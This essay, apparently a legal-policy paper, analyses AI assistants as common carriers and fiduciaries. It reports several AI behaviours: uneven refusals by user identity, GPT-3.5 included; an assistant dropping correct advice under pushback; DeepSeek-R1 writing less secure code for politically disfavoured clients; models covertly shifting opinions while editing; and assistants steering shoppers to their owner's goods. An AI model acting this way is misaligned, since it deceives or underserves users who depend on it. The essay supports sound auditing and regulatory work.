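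OpenAI tested its own products with private data, so outsiders can't reproduce the exact results. The rating model also matched human judges less closely on race than on gender. The experiment changed only the first name in each message, so it could not detect worse service for people who write differently.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, measured how often GPT-3.5 refused requests from different types of user. They sent it more than 225,000 requests, each after an introduction that ChatGPT had written for a type of user. They kept only borderline requests, which the model had refused for some users and answered for others. When asked to argue a conservative position, GPT-3.5 refused 76% of liberal users and 44% of conservative users. When asked to argue a liberal position, it refused 68% of conservative users and 40% of liberal users.

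When users asked for forbidden information, such as how people cheat on tests, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men, and Asian-Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of most other teams. But Li and colleagues also found that refusals of these requests differed significantly between two sets of introductions written for the same ethnic group, so incidental details in the introductions may explain some of the apparent effect of ethnicity. The political results did not have this problem.

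### Later evidence

A user's identity can also affect answers when the user doesn't state it. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and AI systems and added a question to the end of each. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking. In some subjects, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 answered more than half of the questions differently for Black users than for white users, and for women than for men.

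That figure should be read cautiously, because for the medical and legal subjects Kearney and colleagues chose the questions on which each model was least certain and so most likely to change its answer. They measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so a changed answer could have been an improvement. Llama 3 advised Black users to seek medical attention more often than it advised white users to, which could mean needless worry or better care. The earlier conversations also differed in subject, which may explain part of the effect. The finding should still worry anyone who relies on a yes-or-no answer about their legal rights.

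What a user says can affect the quality of an answer as much as who the user is. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a simulated student suggested an answer before asking for help. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, became 14.7% more accurate when the suggestion was right and 15% less accurate when it was wrong. If tenants are mistaken about the law more often than landlords are, an assistant that goes along with its user will serve tenants worse, even if it detects nothing about who they are.

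Requests written in weaker English also tend to get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the results to 34 open models. They graded each request from 1 to 4 on features such as content, vocabulary and spelling. Each extra point on a feature was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added only about 0.21 points.

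The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they tended to mirror poor organisation and limited vocabulary. A tenant who asks an assistant for help because they struggle to organise an argument in English may therefore get a poorly organised letter. Some of the loss of quality was probably unavoidable, because a request with a low content score can be vague as well as clumsy. But when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meaning, the less fluent requests still generally got worse answers. Another model wrote the clumsy English, so tests on real learners' requests would be a useful check.

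*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current models on the same tasks with different simulated users, who varied in behaviour rather than ethnicity or nationality. Each user followed a private description of how to behave. In customer service, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with customers who doubted themselves but 72.0% of those with customers who asked for reasons. Requests for reasons sometimes led the assistant to pass the customer to a manager unnecessarily. Other conversations failed because the customer left before the assistant had finished. Averaged over all 20 models, the gap between the best-served and worst-served type of user was 9.0 points in customer service, 8.1 in coding and 1.6 in mathematics.

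Deng and colleagues separately scored whether the assistant met the needs users expressed. In 43.8% of the coding conversations that produced a working program, the assistant left at least one such need partly or wholly unmet. Students who wanted a hint often got most of the solution. A test that checked only the final answer would have counted these conversations as complete successes.

Meeting a user's wishes can also make an answer worse. In one financial case, Astra correctly identified a hedging strategy, then withdrew the answer when the client challenged it without offering new facts. Astra got full marks for meeting the client's needs but lost marks for the advice. An auditor who relied on user satisfaction would have missed the harm.

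### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek

The quality of an assistant's answers can depend on who the user is working for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. The security firm gave the model 50 coding tasks, paired each with 121 different descriptions of the client, and ran every combination five times. With no description, 19% of the code had security flaws. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%.

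CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or about 43%. This was one striking result among 121 descriptions and was based on only 250 answers, so a repeat might well find a smaller gap. Still, CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for several descriptions that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike sells security products and has a commercial interest in such findings, but it published its method in enough detail for others to test the claim.

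A developer who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Hidden flaws are worse, because the developer may install the program and discover them only after a break-in. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on politically approved content may have linked these names with bad behaviour in general. This explanation is a guess, and the client in Tibet would face the same risk even if it were correct.

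### Why the findings conflict

OpenAI found no gap in quality and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found one of 26 points, but the two studies tested different things. A name such as Mary gives a model little information about a user, while a paragraph about village life in broken English gives it much more. OpenAI also used everyday prompts and asked another model to rate the answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used exam questions with known answers, which can expose an error that a fluent explanation might hide from a rater. It is quite possible that names made little difference in 2024 and that signs of poor education made a large one.

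Simulated users may also misrepresent how well assistants serve real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with human participants working with AI agents. Among those aged 18 to 34, agents succeeded 49.2% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 41.0% with speakers of African American English. The rates for participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria fell in between. Simulated users predicted results best for the Standard American English speakers, so tests that rely on them are less dependable for some of the people an auditor most wants to protect. An auditor needs tests with both simulated and real users, because real participants differ in patience and experience as well as dialect, which complicates tests that use only them.

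### Auditing the answers

Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 questions about rental deposits and asks each one twice, once with the professor's introduction and once with the immigrant's. The assistant gets 86% right for the professor and 81% for the immigrant. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the 5-point gap would be

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0166, or 1.66 points.

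The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1.8 to 8.2 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be small or quite large.

The samples are not independent, though, because both users asked the same questions. Some questions are so easy that the assistant gets them right for everyone, and others defeat it every time. Neither kind says anything about unequal treatment. The useful evidence is in the questions where the results differ. Suppose they came out like this:

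| | Right for the immigrant | Wrong for the immigrant |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the professor | 790 | 70 |
| Wrong for the professor | 20 | 120 |

If the introduction made no difference, the 90 questions with different results should split about evenly. They split 70 to 20. The standard error for matched questions is

√(70 + 20 − (70 − 20)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0094, or 0.94 points.

The interval narrows to between about 3.2 and 6.8 points. Statisticians use McNemar's test for this kind of data. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used chi-square tests, which treat the samples as independent, even though their questions were matched. The large gaps they found would be significant under either test, but a paired test might also have detected some of the smaller gaps they reported as not significant.

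A narrow interval does not prove that the assistant treats immigrants worse in general, because the auditor has tested only one professor and one immigrant, and a stray detail such as a hobby might have caused the gap. The auditor should write many introductions for each group and check that the gap persists across them. The auditor should also ask every question several times, because a model can answer the same user differently each time.

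Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. At the usual threshold for significance, about one comparison in 20 will look like discrimination when there is none. An auditor who tests 100 identities should expect around five such results, and should either set a stricter threshold or repeat the test on fresh questions before accusing anyone.

The accuracy of an answer is easier to score than the quality of a letter. For the deposit letters, graders could check whether each draft states the right amount, cites the right deadline and asks for a remedy the law allows. They should not know which user received which draft. They should score tone separately, since a correct letter can still come with a patronising note. The auditor should test the finished product with its memory switched on as well as the bare model, because an assistant that has read months of someone's email can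 infer their identity from far more than a first name.

### What adequate service would require

A utility's duty of adequate service is fairly easy to define for water, which must be safe and arrive at a usable pressure. There is no equally obvious standard for an AI assistant's answers, and a legislature could choose among at least three possible standards.

The nearest equivalent is a quality floor. A regulator might require an assistant to answer at least 80% of common tenancy questions correctly for every type of user it tests. A floor is easy to understand, and Claude's 69.3% in 2024 would have fallen below it. But the assistant in the example passes with 86% and 81%, so it could keep giving the immigrant worse answers for years. The floor would also have to rise as models improve.

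That gap would violate a rule of equal averages. The rule fits the old ban on undue discrimination well, because two people who ask the same question in the same city are about as similarly situated as customers can be. The provider would have to justify the difference, and it is hard to imagine a good reason for getting the deadline wrong more often for people who left school early. A provider could comply by making the professor's answers worse, but regulators could guard against this by also comparing each group with a user who gives no personal details.

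Averages can also hide large gaps. In *PersonaChatBench*, the type of student made little difference to mathematics scores overall. But on 29 difficult proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 86.2% with a student who liked to learn from examples and 69.0% with a terse, independent one. The difference is only five proofs and may be partly luck, but it is a reason to test important tasks, such as answering questions about evictions, separately from minor ones, such as suggesting recipes.

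The most demanding standard is equal success at each user's own task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. An audit that compared answers to the same questions from American and Ethiopian users could find no discrimination, because both would get the same answers. But Ethiopian users are much more likely to need answers about Ethiopian culture, so identical treatment gives them far worse service.

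This standard comes closest to what people want from an assistant, but it would be unfair to hold a provider liable for every shortfall. Some users' questions are harder to answer, such as those about the tenancy law of a small country, on which there may be few written sources. Users also differ in how much they tell the assistant, and a provider cannot force them to say more. In *PersonaChatBench*'s medical consultations, all 20 models covered more of the necessary questions with a well-informed, forthcoming patient than with a private, hurried one, by an average of 7.1 points. The models also got fewer facts from the private, hurried patient.

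But a provider can train its assistant to ask for missing details. If the tenant forgets to mention the date they moved out, the assistant could ask for it before drafting the letter, since the landlord's deadline may depend on it. The best arrangement would probably legally require a minimum standard of quality and equal accuracy on matched questions. It would also require large providers to publish how well their assistants perform in different languages and on local questions from different countries. Regulators could then press providers to improve where the results are worst, much as telephone regulators extended service to places that were expensive to reach.

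## Carrying a customer's words and composing an answer

A telephone caller supplies the whole message, so the company never has to ask for missing details. An assistant that asks a tenant for a moving-out date and then writes the deposit letter is helping to compose the message. This difference matters legally because American law counts a communications business as a common carrier only if its customers decide what to send.

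### The conduit condition

The leading cases are two 1976 decisions of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. An association of state utility regulators had sued the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones, broadcasting and cable. The second, *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, concerned cable television companies that had to lease channels to paying customers. The FCC wanted to keep the states from regulating two-way messages on those channels. Federal law left carriers' business within a single state to that state, so the court had to decide whether handling such messages was common carriage.

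One test was whether the companies would serve all comers. The other, which the court took from the FCC, was whether customers could "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing", where "intelligence" means information. The court applied the second test generously. Some cable equipment might let a household send back only a rudimentary signal, but the court thought even that could be the customer's own message, because the customer decided whether to send it.

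A tenant's request to an assistant easily passes this test, since the tenant chooses the words and the model receives them. The reply, which is what the tenant wanted, doesn't pass as easily, because the tenant neither wrote it nor knew what it would contain.

The D.C. Circuit also held that a company can be a common carrier for some of its activities and not for others. A court could therefore consider each of an assistant's tasks separately.

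### Dictation, translation, drafting and advice

If the tenant dictates a letter and the assistant types it, the assistant is a conduit, much like a telegraph clerk. Correcting a misspelt street name doesn't change that.

With translation, the tenant controls the meaning but not the words. If a Spanish-speaking tenant writes about a *fianza*, the translator has to judge whether it means a rental deposit or bail. That judgement is only about what the tenant meant, and the tenant could say whether it was right. Translation therefore comes close to meeting the conduit condition.

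Drafting a letter is much further from carrying a customer's words. The tenant supplies some facts and a goal, and the assistant decides whether to open with the photographs or the missed deadline, and whether to threaten legal action. The tenant can still edit the letter and decide whether to send it, which is a good reason to treat it as the tenant's own speech once it is sent, but not a reason to call the assistant a conduit. Similarly, a lawyer who drafts a letter for a client to sign does more than carry the client's words.

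If the tenant asks whether to accept $1,000 and drop the claim, the assistant is giving advice, not carrying a message, so the comparison with a carrier fails completely.

A single conversation can include all four tasks. The tenant may ask for a translation, then a firmer version, then an opinion on whether the firmer version is wise. A law with different duties for each task would have to define the boundaries between them. It could let users choose a mode in which the assistant must reproduce their meaning and add nothing.

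Whether a company carries a customer's words or composes an answer also depends on which layer of the service it provides. A company that rents processors to customers who run an open model with their own instructions has no control over the output and is close to being a conduit. A provider that trained the model and wrote its standing instructions has considerable influence over the output.

### Telephone relay operators

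Relay services let deaf people make telephone calls, and they show how much skill it can take to carry another person's words. In the original version, as the FCC describes it, the deaf caller types to an operator, who speaks the words to the other person and types back the reply. In video relay, the caller signs to an interpreter.

The governing statute, 47 U.S.C. 225, bars relay operators from refusing calls or limiting their length, and treats doing so as a failure to meet "the obligations of common carriers". Operators also may not disclose what the parties said, keep records of it after the call or intentionally alter the conversation.

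The work takes judgment. The National Association of the Deaf (2020) cites FCC rules that require video interpreters to interpret "effectively, accurately, and impartially", using any specialised vocabulary the call needs. American Sign Language has its own grammar, so the interpreter has to construct the English sentences. Operators on typed calls must relay everything word for word unless the user asks for a summary. An operator may help a caller with a speech disability conduct the call if the caller stays in control and doesn't object.

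Someone who composes sentences can therefore still be a conduit, as long as the user controls the meaning. This supports treating translation, and perhaps summaries on request, as carriage, but it doesn't support treating drafting that way. Suppose a deaf tenant rings the landlord and forgets to mention the legal deadline for returning the deposit. An operator who knows the deadline isn't allowed to add it to the conversation. But the tenant would probably be annoyed if an assistant drafting a letter for them knew the deadline and left it out.

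The relay rules would suit an assistant that interprets between a tenant and a landlord who don't share a language. Both people depend on it, and either could fairly complain if it improved the other's argument. The rules' ban on keeping records would require a bigger change, because many assistants store conversations by default.

### Who answers for the words

A business that carries messages without choosing them usually isn't liable for their content. If a landlord slanders a tenant over the telephone, the tenant can't normally sue the telephone company. This protection fits with the duty to carry, because it would be unfair to make a company accept every lawful message and then hold it liable for their content. Newspapers, by contrast, choose what they print and can be liable for it.

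The security expert Bruce Schneier applies this distinction to AI in *AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, June 2026). He argues that Google's AI-written search summaries belong on the newspaper's side because the system rewrites other people's words instead of passing them on. In his view, if a company would be liable for a human writer's mistakes, it should also be liable for its AI's. Otherwise, businesses would have an incentive to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software that nobody has to answer for. He accepts that some AI services might then be too risky to sell.

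The essay responds to a ruling by a regional court in Munich. Google's summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. According to Techdirt, the court issued a temporary injunction and held that the summaries were Google's own content, unlike a list of search results. Schneier also cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had promised.

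*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, can serve as a reply to Schneier, though it isn't addressed to him. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and courts apply it to damages awards as well as to statutes. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide that described a poisonous species as edible. The appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because such liability could deter people from writing about anything practical. FIRE argues that AI developers would react even more strongly than publishers, because developers can't check every sentence in advance and might stop their models from discussing whole subjects.

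The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of harm. The Munich publishers were harmed by false statements about them, and ordinary publishers have long been liable for such statements. The mushroom pickers acted on bad general information, for which even a publisher may escape liability. So even if Schneier's distinction groups a provider with newspapers, the provider isn't liable for every mistake.

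The case of a tenant who misses a hearing because an assistant gave the wrong date falls in between. Every reader of the mushroom guide got the same text, while the assistant answered one person's question about one dispute, much as a lawyer would. FIRE acknowledges that AI systems do more than supply information. Schneier's comparison with a negligent doctor is more persuasive for individual advice like this than for a general summary.

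Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, also protects websites. Under it, an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, though it can still be liable for its own content. The protection does not depend on neutrality, so a social network can remove some posts and promote others without becoming liable for those that remain.

Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that human writers rearrange words they have met before and are still responsible for the result. This answers a defense an AI provider could raise, that its model merely rearranges text other people wrote. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said that a company can have immunity only if it did not contribute to creating the content, according to Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*.

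In March 2026, the court in *Bouck* refused to apply Section 230 at that stage to investors' claims against Meta over fraudulent advertisements, because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to the wording. The court later dismissed the case because of federal securities law, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). The Section 230 ruling suggests that a provider whose AI does something close to drafting may lose its immunity even when a customer supplied the idea and the first draft.

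### Whether an assistant's answers are protected speech

The First Amendment limits a legislature's power to require an assistant to be neutral. The closest precedents concern social media. In 2021 Florida restricted how large platforms could moderate political candidates and news organisations, and Texas barred platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked most of Florida's law in 2022 because it saw moderation as editorial judgement, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law a few months later, reasoning that platforms were censoring other people's speech rather than speaking themselves.

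The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024 because the lower courts had concentrated on a few prominent features, such as Facebook's main feed, without considering everything else the laws might cover, such as private messages. But the majority also said that compiling and curating a feed is expressive, and that a state may not interfere with it just to achieve a better balance of opinions. This reasoning undermines the Fifth Circuit's view. The Court left open whether it applies to feeds based only on users' behaviour, without any standards set by the platform. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves moderation decisions to an AI model.

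An assistant composes its answers, so its provider might seem to have a stronger claim to be speaking than a company that arranges other people's posts. But nobody at the provider chooses or reads a letter the assistant writes for a tenant before it appears, while a newspaper editor knows which articles the paper is printing.

A Florida court considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot after her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the main claims go ahead. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed "to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that powers these chatbots.

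The order was narrower than a finding that the models are not speech, which is how Courthouse News reported it. The Free Speech Center quotes the judge as saying that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage". She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbot produced. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

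Free-speech groups find that outcome worrying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) that answers can reflect choices by both developers and users. Without protection, it says, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) similarly argues that treating output as speech is better than letting the government decide which answers AI may give. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* also favours protection, but acknowledges that it would probably defeat most injury claims unless the chatbot had unlawfully incited violence.

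The users' right to receive speech is a firmer basis for protection than the provider's right to speak. If a state barred assistants from criticising landlords, a tenant would lose help with a lawful letter, whether or not the provider had an opinion on the subject. Relying on the users' right protects them from censorship without giving the provider a defence against every claim by an injured user. A provider's own free-speech claim would be stronger where its staff had made a deliberate choice, such as writing a policy on how the assistant should discuss abortion.

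Later rulings haven't settled the matter. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube over harm to a minor. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, she said *Moody* had not addressed liability for a platform's design, as opposed to its content. That distinction is hard to apply to an assistant, because its tendency to agree with users could be a design feature but appears only in the words of its answers.

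In August, a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds for children. He did not regard feeds based on users' behaviour as the platforms' speech, comparing them to "dumb pipes" and to a mirror of the user's interests. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* points out that a court could deny a company both Section 230 immunity, because the feature is the company's own, and free-speech protection, because the feature conveys no message of its own.

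OpenAI is fighting lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One plaintiff, a widow, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied in October 2026 that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended some of their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

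### Neutrality between people and between viewpoints

A tenants' union might ask an assistant for a leaflet supporting rent control, while a landlords' association asks for one opposing it. If the assistant refuses to support rent control, whoever asks, it treats the two customers alike but favours one viewpoint. If it argues both positions equally well but writes worse leaflets for people with poor English, it is neutral between viewpoints but treats some customers worse than others.

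The old carrier rules mainly protected people. A railway had to sell a ticket to a passenger whatever the passenger's politics, but it never had to give an opinion on a political question. A message carrier was neutral between viewpoints simply by delivering whatever it received. An assistant has to do something more active to be neutral, and people disagree about whether that means refusing to give an opinion, presenting both sides, or arguing whichever side the user wants with equal skill.

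A rule that protects people can still face a free-speech challenge. Colorado passed a law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that building a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge paused enforcement after all three parties asked to suspend deadlines, so the pause doesn't indicate which side is right.

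xAI's argument seems weaker for a rule that covers only accuracy. Requiring an assistant to give every tenant the correct deadline doesn't force the provider to endorse an opinion about tenants. Requiring it to present rent control in a particular way comes much closer to doing so.

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires the AI models that the federal government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An assistant may therefore write a one-sided leaflet on request. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, which makes it an awkward template for a rule meant to be neutral.

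In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Its guidance relied mostly on disclosure, such as documents describing the model and its permitted uses, and on a way for users to report biased answers. It did not set a minimum score for models. The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, and after *Moody* it would be much harder to impose the same rule on assistants sold to the public.

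### Company tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests in late 2025, and they measured different things. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with the wording of each topic varying from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
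- giving political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than its earlier models. Strongly worded liberal prompts affected the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones. When OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real traffic, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most people don't ask about politics, so this rate is weak evidence of how often political answers are biased. At that rate, a service that gave two billion answers a day would produce up to 200,000 with signs of political bias.

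Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help for opposing political positions, such as essays defending each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model's two answers were equally thorough and engaged. It rated 97% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairs as even-handed, 96% of Grok 4's, 95% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 94% of its own. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. The top four scores are too close for their order to mean much, particularly since an Anthropic model was the judge.

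Anthropic's method fits the deposit dispute better because it compares the help each side gets. OpenAI's is better suited to someone who wants an impartial explanation, since it counts amplifying the user's slant as a fault. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing arguments, which Opus 4.1 did in 46% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Acknowledging them more often may be better in an essay, but a tenant would not necessarily want the landlord's best arguments in a demand letter.

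Human judges can also see slant that a company's grader might miss. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans compare 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw most of the models as leaning left. An accurate answer can favour one side, so perceived slant doesn't prove bias, but a provider that wants both sides to trust its assistant can't ignore it.

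### When editing changes an opinion

None of these tests measures whether an assistant preserves what a user has already written, which is the kind of neutrality closest to a conduit's. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve the writing of people's social media posts on contested subjects while preserving each writer's voice and meaning. Five classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

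The edits often shifted the opinion a post expressed. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to five of the six subjects, including feminism and abortion, and less favourable to atheism. Other models showed broadly similar patterns. The main analysis left out edits that reversed the writer's position, because the writer would presumably notice them, so a user might well accept the shifts that remained.

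A model's stated opinions only roughly predicted how it edited. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and on atheism, models' stated opinions were favourable but their edits weakened posts that supported it. An auditor who only asked an assistant for its opinions could therefore miss the effect or get its direction wrong.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what might happen if many people used the same editor. In the simplest version, the editor turns an opinion x into

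mx + (1 − m)ν,

where ν is the position towards which the editor pulls and m is the weight it leaves on the writer's own view. Readers adjust their opinions partly towards the edited posts they see, then write new posts, which the editor shifts again. If everyone gives the same weight λ to their original opinion and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the editor's initial shift multiplied by

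(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose average opinion starts at 0.4, the editor pulls posts towards 0.7, and m is 0.8. The first round of edits moves the average post by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.6, and average opinion eventually moves by about 0.095. If people are more easily influenced and λ is 0.1, the multiplier is about 3.2, and average opinion eventually moves by about 0.19.

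In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, where 60% used Gemma to edit posts about abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. Nobody has observed this amplification in real opinions. The simulated users who edited with Gemma accepted every change, and the rest used no AI at all. Real people reject some edits, use different models and meet arguments outside the network. The measured shifts in individual posts are much stronger evidence than the simulated effect on society.

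A provider's instructions can also slant an answer. The same researchers used X's published instructions to reproduce its "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok supplies background to a user's post. They tested 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Of Grok's statements about the supporting posts, 35% agreed with the post and 10% opposed it, while for the opposing posts more than half agreed and only 4% opposed. Most of the difference came from one instruction, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

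That instruction never mentions abortion, so a rule against intentionally building in partisan judgements might not cover it. The relay operator's duty has the same gap. It forbids only intentional alteration, and nothing suggests that Google meant Gemma to change people's views on feminism. Tsirtsis and colleagues think the EU's existing laws on AI and online platforms probably don't cover such changes either.

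A narrower duty could apply when an assistant offers to polish or translate text without changing its meaning. If the tenant writes that the landlord has probably made an honest mistake, the polished letter shouldn't accuse the landlord of theft. The provider would have to test whether edits consistently push opinions in one direction, correct any substantial drift and show users what has changed. This duty would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a general rule of political balance, because it would protect the opinion the user chose to express.

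## What loyalty to a user adds to service without discrimination

An assistant could charge the tenant and the landlord the same price, answer both accurately, preserve every opinion in their letters, and still serve someone else's interests. For example, it might recommend the same law firm to both because the firm pays the provider a commission. This isn't discrimination, since both get the same advice on the same terms. But a lawyer who secretly took such a commission would breach a duty of loyalty that carriers never owed.

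### The parts of loyalty

A fiduciary must not act under an undisclosed conflict of interest or make a secret profit, and must keep the client's confidences and use its judgement for the client's benefit.

Under the rule on conflicts, a lawyer who owns a stake in the landlord's company must say so before advising the tenant, who can then carry on or find someone else. A railway has no similar duty to its passengers. It can advertise the hotel at the end of the line in every carriage without telling them that it owns the hotel. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, but it did so to protect rival producers, such as mining companies that needed the railway to get their coal to market.

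The rule on profits is strict. In *Keech v. Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have renewed it. Courts don't require proof of a loss because a client can rarely prove what a fiduciary would have done without the temptation. A carrier, by contrast, keeps whatever it earns from lawful charges.

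The duties of carriers and fiduciaries are most alike on confidentiality. Telephone relay operators may not disclose what callers say, and lawyers may not disclose what clients tell them. But a fiduciary also may not use a client's information for its own benefit. If the tenant tells an assistant that they are short of cash and would settle for $1,000, the provider could keep that secret and still breach a duty of loyalty by using it to sell the tenant an expensive loan.

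Carrier law has no equivalent of the duty to use judgement for the client. A lawyer who notices that a tenant they represent has a second claim, over a broken boiler, should mention it, whereas a postal clerk should not even read the tenant's letter.

Care is a separate duty, and carriers of goods owed more of it than lawyers do, because they were liable for nearly any loss and not only for losses caused by carelessness. In *Forward v. Pittard* (1785), Lord Mansfield held a carrier liable for a customer's hops destroyed in a fire, even though the carrier had not caused it. He compared the carrier to an insurer. Only an act of God or of the king's enemies would have excused the carrier. Passengers had less protection than goods, partly because they can look after themselves, but nineteenth-century American courts still required carriers to take the highest practicable care of them. In 1998,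 in a case about a collapsing bus seat, New York's top court replaced that standard with ordinary reasonable care.

A legislature could sensibly apply the old rule for goods to agents that make payments. If one of OpenAI's dots sent the tenant's rent to a fraudster, the company would have to repay it, and the tenant would not have to prove how the software had failed. But even the strictest duty of care would not require the agent to take the tenant's side, just as a railway that must get the tenant safely to the deposit hearing has no duty to help them win.

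### Steering every shopper

Suppose the company that owns an assistant also runs an online shop. The landlord and the tenant each ask the assistant for a kit to repair a scratched floor. It recommends the company's own $40 kit to them and to everyone else who asks, although another shop sells an equally good one for $28. All users receive the same service, but after a million sales they have overpaid by a total of $12 million.

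Audits that detect discrimination would miss this kind of disloyalty, because every user gets the same answer. To detect it, an auditor has to keep the user the same and change who profits. The auditor could show the assistant identical kits at identical prices and switch the sellers' names. If the assistant recommended a kit 80% of the time under its owner's name and 30% of the time under an unrelated seller's, the owner's interest would be the most likely explanation.

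The rival shop might be able to complain under a rule against undue discrimination, as independent developers can when a provider favours its own products. A remedy for the shop might also help users, but only incidentally. If the rival paid for equal treatment, the assistant could recommend both expensive kits and leave out a cheap one from a third shop. Neither company would have reason to complain, but users would still be overpaying.

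An assistant may steer customers far more effectively than advertising does. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, point out that targeted advertisements rely on statistical guesses about large groups, and that very few people click on them. An agent that has read someone's messages for years can tailor its suggestions to that person. Users who let it shop for them also have less opportunity to compare prices themselves.

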